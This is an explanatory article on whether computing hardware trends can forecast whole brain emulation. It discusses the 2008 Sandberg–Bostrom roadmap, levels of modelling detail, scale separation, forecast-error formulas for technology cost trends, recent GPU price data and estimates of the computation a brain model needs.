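# How far computing hardware trends can support forecasts when the required modelling detail is unknown

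## The forecasting problem: a known trend and an unknown requirement

A hardware-based forecast uses the growth of computing power to predict when a technology will arrive. The forecaster extends the past trend in how much computation a given sum of money buys, estimates how much computation the technology needs, and finds the year when the trend reaches that amount. The standard example is whole brain emulation, a proposed computer model of a brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as the brain does. Nobody has built one yet, even for a worm.

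Most discussion of the case goes back to a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom turned its discussions into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They thought emulation was unusually well suited to forecasting because the goal looked well defined and seemed reachable by extending existing technologies. By contrast, they saw no clear measure of how far away success in artificial intelligence was.

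One half of such a forecast, the growth of computing power, has a long record. Computer scientists measure a machine's speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second. (FLOP, without the S, is a total count. A machine running at 10^18 FLOPS for 100 seconds performs 10^20 FLOP.) Computing power per dollar has grown roughly exponentially since electronic computers appeared around 1940. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it increased by a factor of ten every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on which machines they counted. How long this growth will continue is open to debate.

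The other half of the problem is the requirement, the computing power that the model needs, which has no trend to extrapolate. The roadmap's estimates range from 10^15 FLOPS, if it is enough to model the average activity of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOPS, if the model must follow single molecules. This gap of 28 orders of magnitude comes almost entirely from not knowing how much detail a brain model needs.

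### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. A simulation matches some of a system's outputs, by whatever means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause those outputs.

They give a formal version. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that depends on the current state and the input:

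x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

The output is a function of the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same as the system's rule f once each model state is paired off with one state of the original.

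*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the details of the writer's brain.

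Strictly applied, the formal definition is too demanding. A chaotic system diverges from any copy whose starting state differs even slightly, and three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict standard. Brains keep working despite their own noise, so if a model's errors were smaller than that noise, its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. What such an emulation said would stay within the range of what the person could have said, but it would not predict their actual words.

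The definition also requires the model to reproduce the internal workings "at some suitable level of description". The requirement is hard to estimate because the definition doesn't specify which level is suitable. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the steps of its processor, but not its electrons. Programmers know they can leave the electrons out because engineers designed the machine that way. Nobody has design documents for the brain that would show which details a model can omit.

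### Level of detail

A model's level of detail is the smallest kind of part it represents. The roadmap uses a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala, a participant, introduced at the workshop. Three of these levels are enough to show the problem.

The smallest part of a spiking neural network is the neuron together with its connections. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires a pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The network represents the neuron's shape and chemistry only through a few adjustable numbers.

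A compartment model divides each neuron into many short segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the cell membrane. Unlike a model that treats the neuron as a single point, it can show how two signals arriving on the same branch can interact differently from two on separate branches.

At the molecular level, the model tracks individual molecules, including their positions and speeds. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain contains about 10^25 molecules.

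More detailed models need much more computation. They have more parts, each part has more properties to update, and smaller parts move faster, so the computer has to update them more often. A thousand updates per simulated second may be enough to simulate spikes, while the roadmap assumes 10^15 for molecules.

The need for theory falls as models become more detailed. Someone who builds a spiking model must already know the overall effect of the chemistry inside a neuron, including how strongly each input counts, how connections change with use, and which processes can safely be ignored. If that summary is wrong, the model is wrong, however fast the computer. Someone who models molecules needs mainly the mechanics of molecules, which physicists understand fairly well. The behaviour of channels, synapses and whole neurons should then emerge from the calculation, whether or not anybody understands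 it. Computing power can therefore partly substitute for knowledge of the brain. This is a large part of why a hardware trend looked relevant to brain emulation, and it led Sandberg and Bostrom to expect that the first emulations might run at a finer level than later ones, since their builders would not yet know what to leave out.

The substitution requires someone to measure the starting state. A fine-grained model needs enormous quantities of simple data (what each molecule is and where it sits). A coarse model needs less data, but the data are much harder to interpret. Even a model at an intermediate level of detail needs data that are hard to collect. Neuroscientists have had a connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) for the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and they now have complete ones for the fruit fly. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the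 largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The electron microscopes that produce most connectomes also reveal very little about which receptors and channels sit where, and these determine how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires.

The computing requirement also depends on whether fine detail is needed throughout the brain. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop, thought it less likely that anyone would have to map every protein or molecule in a brain (interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014). But he did think researchers would have to study them thoroughly in representative samples to learn how to set the parameters of a coarser model. If he is right, discovering the model's rules takes much finer detail than running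 it, and the computing requirement depends only on the detail needed to run it.

### Scale separation

Whether a coarse model can work depends on scale separation, which means that one can compute a system's large-scale behaviour without tracking its smaller parts individually. Scale separation tends to hold when the large and small processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, speed or energy. Sandberg and Bostrom explain it using the examples of a laser, a digital computer and a turbulent fluid.

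A laser contains roughly 10^23 atoms, all interacting with the light inside it. Tracking them individually would take several equations for each atom, far more than any computer could solve. But at the point where the laser switches on, the light changes very slowly compared with the atoms, so the atoms settle almost instantly into the state that fits the light around them. A physicist can therefore replace the atoms with their settled response, which leaves an equation for the light alone that gives accurate answers.

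In a digital computer, the gap lies between electric currents and logic. The voltage in a circuit fluctuates constantly, but the circuit treats any voltage in one range as a 1 and any voltage in another as a 0, so fluctuations within a range don't affect the result. An emulator therefore only needs to track the bits.

Turbulence has no gap between large and small scales. When water flows fast past an obstacle, large eddies form and break up into smaller ones, down to eddies so small that friction stops them. Eddies of every size are active at once and affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting the large scale of such a system is impossible without simulating the entire small scale.

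This is somewhat too strong. Engineers routinely compute the large eddies and use an approximate rule for the small ones, which works tolerably if the largest and smallest are far enough apart in size. Even the most exact calculations of turbulence normally start from equations for small parcels of fluid, not for molecules. Turbulent water does have scale separation between the molecules and the parcels, but it lacks a further gap at larger scales, where a modeller would most like one.

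The brain might be similar, with a usable gap at one level and none at the levels above it. The roadmap lists several places where the gap could lie. Perhaps a simple rule for how a synapse passes on signals can replace its chemistry, or concentrations can replace individual molecules. It is less likely that only the joint activity of minicolumns (small groups of neurons in the cortex) matters. If there is no gap above the finest level, any coarser model might leave out something that changes the behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this would make whole brain emulation infeasible.

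They also cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. Small disturbances in a brain can therefore grow into differences in behaviour. However, the experiment is evidence mainly against models that average over groups of neurons, because spiking models already represent each neuron individually. It does not show whether a model must also represent anything smaller than a neuron.

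A more general objection is that engineers put scale separation into computers on purpose, while nothing would have led evolution to produce it in brains. But scale separation also occurs in systems nobody designed. Astronomers, for example, can predict the orbits of the planets without knowing what the planets are made of. Natural selection may also favour parts that work reliably despite molecular noise. Locating any such gap in a brain will take experiments rather than argument, such as modelling the same small piece of nervous system at several levels and seeing which models behave like the original. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question.

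### The intersection method and the three claims

The intersection method dates a technology to the year when affordable computing power reaches the requirement. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the requirement, fix a budget (usually $1 million), and extend the hardware trend until that budget buys enough computing power. They call the result the earliest year for an emulation at that level. For a human brain, the faster trend gives 2008 for a model of neuron groups and 2019 for spiking neurons, while the slower trend gives 2201 for single molecules.

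Because computing power grows exponentially, a forecast can tolerate large errors in the estimated requirement. By one estimate, a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years. Rough numbers are therefore reasonable within one level of detail. Across levels of detail, however, the requirements span 28 orders of magnitude, and the same rule gives a range of well over a century.

People use dates of this kind to support three different claims, and often slide from one to another.

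The *sufficiency claim* is that hardware will be good enough by a certain date. It depends on the assumed requirement not being too low and on the hardware trend continuing. Sandberg and Bostrom's main conclusion is a claim of this type: if electrophysiological models (roughly, compartment models) are enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century. All the uncertainty about the level of detail is in that condition. A forecast without it would have to assume a level fine enough to be safely sufficient, and would therefore give a later date.

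The *not-before claim* is that the technology cannot arrive until a certain date. The word "earliest" invites this reading, but the claim needs the opposite kind of evidence, namely that the assumed requirement is not too high. The claim would fail if a coarser level of detail turned out to work, or if a project had a cleverer algorithm, specialised chips, a bigger budget, or a willingness to run the model slower than real time. On the roadmap's slower trend, a compartment model would not be available for $1 million until 2068, but a project with $1 billion could have one about 19 years sooner.

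The *arrival claim* is that the technology will appear at about the date in question. This holds only in a hardware-limited scenario, where computing power is the last necessary ingredient to arrive. Emulation also needs scanned brains and a way to turn the scans into working models, which have their own timetables. Modellers use recordings of neural activity to fit and check their models. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) gives an extrapolation that puts recording every neuron in a mouse brain between two decades and a century away.

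Nobody had emulated a human brain at any price by the end of 2019. That is evidence against the claim that emulation would arrive that year, but by itself it is almost no evidence about whether the hardware was sufficient. Machines have since grown a great deal. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, within a factor of ten of the number of connections that the roadmap assumes for a human brain. But the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 was about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so a simulator on the scale of *CerebroSim* has no human connectome to run.

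How much warning there would be also depends on which ingredient comes last. If computing power comes last, Sandberg and Bostrom expect a visible progression of emulations of increasingly complex animals before human ones. If scanning resolution or the understanding of neurons comes last, powerful computers will already be available, and the step from simple brains to human ones could be quick. Overshoot is the computing power available at that point beyond what emulation requires.

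An error in the estimated requirement affects the three claims differently. If the estimate is too high, the sufficiency claim still holds but the not-before claim may fail. An estimate that is too low has the opposite effect. The arrival claim can fail even when the estimate is right. How well each claim can be supported while the required level of detail is unknown depends first on how reliable the trend is.

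## How reliable the hardware trend is

Sandberg and Bostrom draw on three trends in processing power, which show a tenfold increase every 3.7, 3.9 and 6.4 years. The trends cover different kinds of machine, and only the slowest is based on a long record of prices. Sandberg and Bostrom give 4.8 years for a tenfold increase in memory per dollar.

### Where the roadmap's rates come from

For ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom used John McCallum's dataset of computer prices and speeds, which rates machines in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). After correcting for inflation, they found that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Scientific models mostly do arithmetic on fractional numbers, which FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measures better, and FLOPS had grown a little more slowly than MIPS. Adjusting for this lengthens the time for a tenfold rise to 6.4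 years. When they used scores on LINPACK, a standard test of arithmetic speed, a tenfold rise took 7.7 years, but fewer machines had such scores.

The 3.9-year rate comes from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It tracks the speed of the machine in 500th place, which cost around $10 million in 2008, and is not adjusted for cost.

The 3.7-year rate, which the roadmap calls supercomputer price-performance, has the weakest basis. Supercomputer prices are seldom public, so Sandberg and Bostrom took a single price, about $100 million for the Roadrunner machine at Los Alamos, and assumed that computing power per dollar would improve from there as fast as the Top500 machines had gained speed since 1993. But they note that those machines had gained speed partly by containing more processors each year. Extra processors cost money, so someone with a fixed budget doesn't get that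 part of the growth.

The dates in the faster column of the roadmap's table also seem to contain an error. The table gives 2019 as the year when $1 million buys 10^18 FLOPS, the requirement for a spiking model. But the appendix's formula puts the price at about $104 million in 2019, falling to $1 million only in 2026. Every date in the column fits a budget of $100 million, the price of Roadrunner. Correcting the error moves all the dates back to about seven years later.

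The ordinary-computer trend averages 5.6 years per tenfold increase over the whole record, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years, but the rate varied widely within that record. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted 20-year stretches separately, they got roughly 3.5, 4.4 and 8.7 years per tenfold increase. The slowest stretch was the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because cheap home computers with weak processors had flooded the market. A forecaster in 1990 with 20 years of good data would have projected less than half the growth rate that followed.

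The amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, but the time to fetch data from it improved tenfold only every 18.9 years. For discs, the figures were 3.5 and 29.3 years. A computer's capacity to hold a model has therefore grown much faster than the speed at which it can read the model back.

### Forecast errors across many technologies

One way to test a trend's reliability is to extend it as it stood at earlier dates and see how far off the forecasts were. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, to compare several rules for predicting costs. These included the generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which they fall by a constant percentage every time the total number of units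 ever made doubles.

Wright's law did best, but Moore's law did nearly as well because production of most of these technologies had grown exponentially, so the two rules made nearly the same predictions. Nagy and colleagues also found that computing hardware improves in the same way as other technologies, only faster, which justifies using other technologies to estimate the errors. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between rules. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends much more on how steady the particular technology has been than on which rule the forecaster picks.

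Agreement between the two rules doesn't confirm that either is accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one rule's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this kind of test into a formula for the size of the error. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

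y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in y (negative if the cost is falling), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In an ordinary trend model, the cost returns to the trend line after a bad year, but in a random walk the setback is permanent and later progress starts from the higher cost.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. Write Ξ for the expected squared error in log cost, divided by the estimate of K². Then

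Ξ(τ) = [(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, so more past data can't reduce it. The second term, τ²/m, comes from estimating the slope from a limited record, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. It grows with the square of the horizon, so it exceeds the first term once the horizon is longer than the record. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K as well.

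Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies, using only six years of data for each forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Good and bad years tend to come in runs. They therefore let part of each year's shock, a fraction θ, carry over into the next year, which changes the formula to

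Ξ(τ) = [(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × A*/(1 + θ²)

A* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²] × (τ + τ²/m)

Setting θ to zero gives back the simpler version. A value of 0.63 matched the observed errors well.

### A twenty-year example

The longest computing series in Farmer and Lafond's data is the cost of a transistor. It covers 38 years and so gives 37 yearly changes. The average change μ is −0.50, which means a tenfold fall every 4.6 years, and K is 0.24.

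For a 20-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 20 + 400/37, or 30.8, and the simple formula gives Ξ = 32.6. Multiplying the square root of Ξ, 5.7, by K gives a typical error of 1.37 in log cost, or a factor of about 4. With θ at 0.63, Ξ rises to 60.3 and the typical error to 1.86, or a factor of about 6.4.

An error of a factor of 6.4 is small next to the factor of 22,000 by which the trend predicts cost will fall over the same 20 years. The natural log of cost falls by 0.50 a year, so an error of 1.86 in the log, which is a factor of 6.4, amounts to 3.7 years. A forecast that transistors will reach a certain price in 20 years therefore has a typical error of about four years, and the error will be larger than that roughly one time in three.

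Transistors improved unusually steadily, though. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically, and the fitted relationship gives a K of about 0.40 for a technology that improves as fast as transistors did. Computer memory chips (DRAM) are more typical, with μ at −0.45 and K at 0.38 over 37 years. The same calculation gives an error of 6.6 years for a 20-year DRAM forecast.

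Other tests show no consistent direction of error. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on a processor from 1970 to 2014. The figures for the next four years all fell within the predicted range. The review also describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than every method predicted. By contrast, Farmer and Lafond found that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

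### What happened after 2008

The roadmap is now old enough to check, mostly against graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images and now do most of the world's large-scale arithmetic. Their speed depends on the precision of the numbers they work with. A number stored in 16 binary digits (bits) is much less precise than a 64-bit number but takes far less circuitry to multiply. The Top500 ranks supercomputers by 64-bit arithmetic, but AI companies mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

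Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and artificial intelligence, found that computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 8.2 years among GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, or every 6.9 years among those used for machine learning. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied the largest manufacturer's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Their growth rates imply a tenfold rise every 6.7 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 8.5 years for 32-bit, before adjusting for inflation. All four rates are close to the roadmap's rate for ordinary computers or somewhat slower, and much slower than a tenfold rise every 3.7 years.

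More recent growth has been faster. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, which is a tenfold gain every 5.8 years (90% interval 4.5 to 7.5 years). Almost all the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Before that, it was only 6% a year. Three years is too short a record for extrapolation, and Farmer and Lafond's formula doesn't work with three or fewer yearly changes.

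The growth rates don't show what a given amount of computing costs, which also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips for 10^18 FLOPS at the end of 2025 cost about $11 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $6 million in 8-bit. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's H200 chip at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so 10^18 FLOPS would cost $390 million at about $26,000 per chip.

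Epoch AI's sales data start in early 2023, when 10^18 FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $29 million. Its comparison of a 2016 chip, the P100, with a current one implies that the same performance cost a little over $400 million in 2016. Interpolating smoothly between the two gives roughly $100 million in 2019. The table compares these prices with what the roadmap's two price formulas predict, in 2007 dollars (worth about 50% more than today's).

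| Cost of 10^18 FLOPS | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, supercomputer formula | $104 million | $2.5 million |
| Roadmap, ordinary-computer formula | $5.6 billion | $640 million |
| AI chips, 8-bit | no estimate | $6 million |
| AI chips, 16-bit | about $100 million | $11 million |
| NVIDIA H200, 32-bit | not yet on sale | $390 million |

Which of the roadmap's forecasts came true depends on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the price in 2025 was close to the slow forecast. In 16-bit arithmetic, it matched the fast forecast in 2019 but was several years behind it by 2025. The 8-bit and 32-bit prices differ by a factor of about 65, or about 11 years of progress at recent rates. Confusing these two formats therefore introduces a larger error at the starting point than the trend itself typically produces over 20 years.

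The trend also depends on which products are counted. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate about whether to include consumer graphics cards, which cost about $0.20 per billion FLOPS. If they are included, 10^18 FLOPS would have cost $200 million in 2008, less than the same amount of 32-bit computing power cost with H200 chips 17 years later. Data-centre chips have large profit margins, and their designers have used the extra circuitry for low-precision arithmetic.

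This gain from lower precision is hard to repeat. NVIDIA has claimed a thousandfold improvement in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, a rate known as Huang's law, but the comparison starts with 16-bit arithmetic and ends with 4-bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the claim implies growth of 138% a year, about twice the rate they find at fixed precision. They consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. A forecaster who fits a curve to each year's best headline speed would be assuming further gains from lower precision, though manufacturers have little room left to reduce it.

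According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed of NVIDIA's best chips in high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, because AI customers have little use for it. AMD still caters for scientific users, and its top chip in 2025 was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's in 64-bit arithmetic. Hardware trends follow what the largest customers want to buy, so a brain emulation project would benefit fully from them only if its models could run on the lower-precision arithmetic that AI companies use.

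Memory has improved more slowly than the roadmap projected, at least on GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory per dollar of GPU grew by only 9% a year, or tenfold in about 27 years. A model running on those chips would have to use this memory, but the comparison with the 4.8-year figure isn't a fair one, since GPUs use a faster and more expensive kind of memory and the dollars pay for the whole device. The speed at which data move in and out of GPU memory grew by about 8% a year per dollar, so a model that spends most of its time moving data has gained much less since 2008 than the FLOPS figures suggest.

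All these prices understate the cost of a working machine. They assume the chips' theoretical top speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a chip can sustain this speed only briefly before it overheats. Electricity and cooling add to the purchase price, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out about its own series. Epoch AI has also calculated prices that include the surrounding server and its connections. Such extra costs shift the date once, and they leave the growth rate unchanged if they stay in proportion to chip prices.

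### Bigger machines and cheaper computing

The largest computers have grown much faster than computing has become cheaper. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computation used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold every 20 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit computation per dollar grew 41% a year, which accounts for only about a quarter of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest came from building larger machines, the biggest of which now contain more than 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars.

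A not-before claim depends on the largest machine, since somebody might be willing to pay for it. A hundred thousand H100 chips, the H200's predecessor, have a combined top speed of about 10^20 FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, a thousand times what $1 million would buy. But projecting the growth of such machines decades ahead assumes that budgets will also keep growing exponentially. The cost of the largest machines, now several billion dollars, can grow a hundredfold only once or twice before it exceeds the output of the world economy. After that, the machines can grow only about as fast as cheaper computing and economic growth allow.

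Electricity also limits how large machines can get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the largest AI supercomputers already use as much power as a medium-sized city. So far this hasn't stopped computing from getting cheaper. The power rating of NVIDIA's best chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, but Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55% a year among the best chips. Power is therefore a reason to expect growth in the size of the largest machines to slow before growth in computing per dollar does.

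Sandberg and Bostrom expected heat to become the main obstacle eventually. They cite a study by DeBenedictis that put the limit of existing technology for massively parallel machines between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. Today's largest machines are within that range if one counts 16-bit arithmetic. Reaching the range hasn't stopped progress, but most of the roadmap's requirements lie above it, so the roadmap's later dates always depended on some successor to present-day chips.

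### The error in years

Farmer and Lafond's formula, with θ = 0.63, gives these standard errors for the date at which a cost trend reaches a given level.

| Forecast horizon | Transistors | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 20 years | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 40 years | 6.2 years | 10.9 years |

For computing power per dollar, the memory column is safer to use. GPU prices have improved more slowly than transistor prices did in Farmer and Lafond's data, and slower progress takes longer to make up the same random shock to cost. If K were 0.24 and computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 8.5 years, the error at 20 years would be 6.9 years. A reasonable allowance for error in the trend alone is about 4 years either way at a horizon of 10 years, 7 at 20 and 11 at 40. Doubling these figures gives a range that should contain the true date about 95% of the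 time.

The 40-year figure deserves the least confidence, because Farmer and Lafond tested their formula only up to 20 years. It also assumes that the average rate of progress stays the same. If the curve levels off as chips approach physical limits, the dates will be later than the formula allows. A forecast for the 2060s should therefore have a wider margin of error on the late side than on the early side.

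## Estimating how much computation a brain model needs

Forecasters most often estimate the requirement by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the number of operations needed to update one part and the number of updates per second. Other methods start from a piece of the brain that engineers can already imitate, the brain's energy supply, or the amount of signalling inside it. The estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, partly because the methods estimate different things.

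### Counting parts

In a spiking neural network, most of the work lies in the connections, because each neuron has thousands of them. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections in a human brain, 10 operations to update each one, and 1,000 updates per second:

10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOPS

Their table nevertheless gives 10^18, and they base their dates for this level on that figure. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also notes the inconsistency.

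The table below shows the roadmap's inputs and printed results for all eleven levels of detail. The last column gives the memory needed to hold the model's current state, in terabytes (TB, 10^12 bytes).

| Level | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | Printed FLOPS | Memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | 100–1,000? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2. Brain regions | 10^7 connections | ? | ? | ? | 0.00003 |
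| 3. Neuron populations | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
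| 9. Locations of complexes | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 11. Quantum interactions | about 10^26 atoms | ? | 10^13–10^20 | ? | ? |

The question marks appear in the roadmap itself. Nobody knows what a "module" at the top of the scale would have to compute. The model at the bottom would need a quantum computer, and FLOPS don't measure a quantum computer's power.

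The figure for electrophysiology (compartment models) is also uncertain by a factor of ten. The roadmap allows 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which comes to 10^21 FLOPS. The printed figure of 10^22 would require 1,000 operations per compartment at every time step, of which there are ten per millisecond. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS for a model with the same number of compartments and 1,200 operations each. That figure appears to cover one simulated millisecond, so a full second would take 1.2 × 10^21 operations.

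Mistakes like these are small compared with the differences between levels of detail. The computation required, when multiplied correctly, grows by 24 orders of magnitude from spiking neurons to single molecules. Twelve of these come from the number of updates, ten from the number of parts, and two from the arithmetic per part, so the choice of time step matters more than the number of molecules.

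In a 2018 talk cited by Carlsmith, Henry Markram, founder of the Blue Brain Project, a large Swiss brain simulation effort, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOPS. That is more than 13 orders of magnitude below the roadmap's figure for a molecular model. The gap may arise because a model that follows chemical reactions can take much longer time steps than one that follows the movements of every molecule, though both are molecular in some sense.

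### Counting signals instead of time steps

The roadmap's formula for spiking neurons counts a computation at every connection a thousand times a second, although most connections are idle most of the time. Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive at synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other). He calls this the mechanistic method and uses it to estimate how much computation is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He argues that what happens inside a cell affects performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model can therefore leave out any internal process whose effect on those signals it can summarise.

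Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second. Many earlier estimates assumed rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith's lower rates are based largely on Peter Lennie's 2003 calculation of how much energy a spike uses. Lennie found that if cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

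The simplest model of an arriving spike takes one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for a more realistic model that also follows the current as it rises and fades. A range of 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS, which Carlsmith finds plausible for signalling and learning together.

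Most of the gap between this range and the 10^19 FLOPS from the roadmap's inputs comes from how the estimates count synapse updates, not from disagreement about the brain. Updating a synapse 1,000 times a second takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much work as updating it only when a spike arrives. The second method saves that work only if the hardware and software can skip idle synapses efficiently.

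Carlsmith's range also depends on the brain's other processes taking little computation to model. These include the slow chemical signals that adjust whole groups of neurons, and the activity of glia, non-neuronal cells that may take part in processing. He thinks these processes may well matter to performance but won't add comparable amounts of computation. Not all the experts he consulted agreed that the brain can be modelled so simply. For example, synapses release their chemical signals somewhat at random, which Carlsmith expects to take little computation to imitate, but Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told him that the brain might control this randomness in more complicated ways.

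Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. These are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts he consulted, who numbered more than 30, were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards lower requirements. He also found that some experts accept a simple model until there is strong evidence that it leaves out something important, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows it doesn't. With so little evidence either way, an expert's estimate depends largely on which of these assumptions they start from.

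Agreement with older estimates adds little support. Carlsmith lists nine that multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, with results from 10^12 to 10^17 in various units. They differ mostly in their numbers of synapses and spikes, but all assume that a spike at a synapse is the right thing to count, so all nine are wrong if that assumption is wrong.

### The cost of a single neuron

A model must also calculate what each neuron does with its inputs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest spiking neuron model, which adds up its inputs and slowly leaks charge, takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes, take a few hundred to well over a thousand. A compartment model repeats such calculations for each segment of the neuron. Some models have thousands of segments, although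 two to five may be enough for many purposes.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how complicated one neuron's behaviour is. They started with a detailed compartment model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it artificial input spikes, and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the output from the input, millisecond by millisecond. An accurate match required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors pass much more current where the membrane voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can reinforce one another.

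The result is evidence against treating such a neuron as a device that only adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. It is much weaker evidence about how much computation a model of the neuron needs. Suppose a fitted network takes 10 million operations per simulated millisecond, which is plausible for a network of this kind. This is 10^10 FLOPS per neuron, or 10^21 FLOPS for a brain of 10^11 neurons, which is at the very top of what Carlsmith thinks likely. But five compartments running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take only about 6,000 operations per millisecond. If they reproduced everything about the neuron that matters to the brain, the model would need less than a thousandth of the computation.

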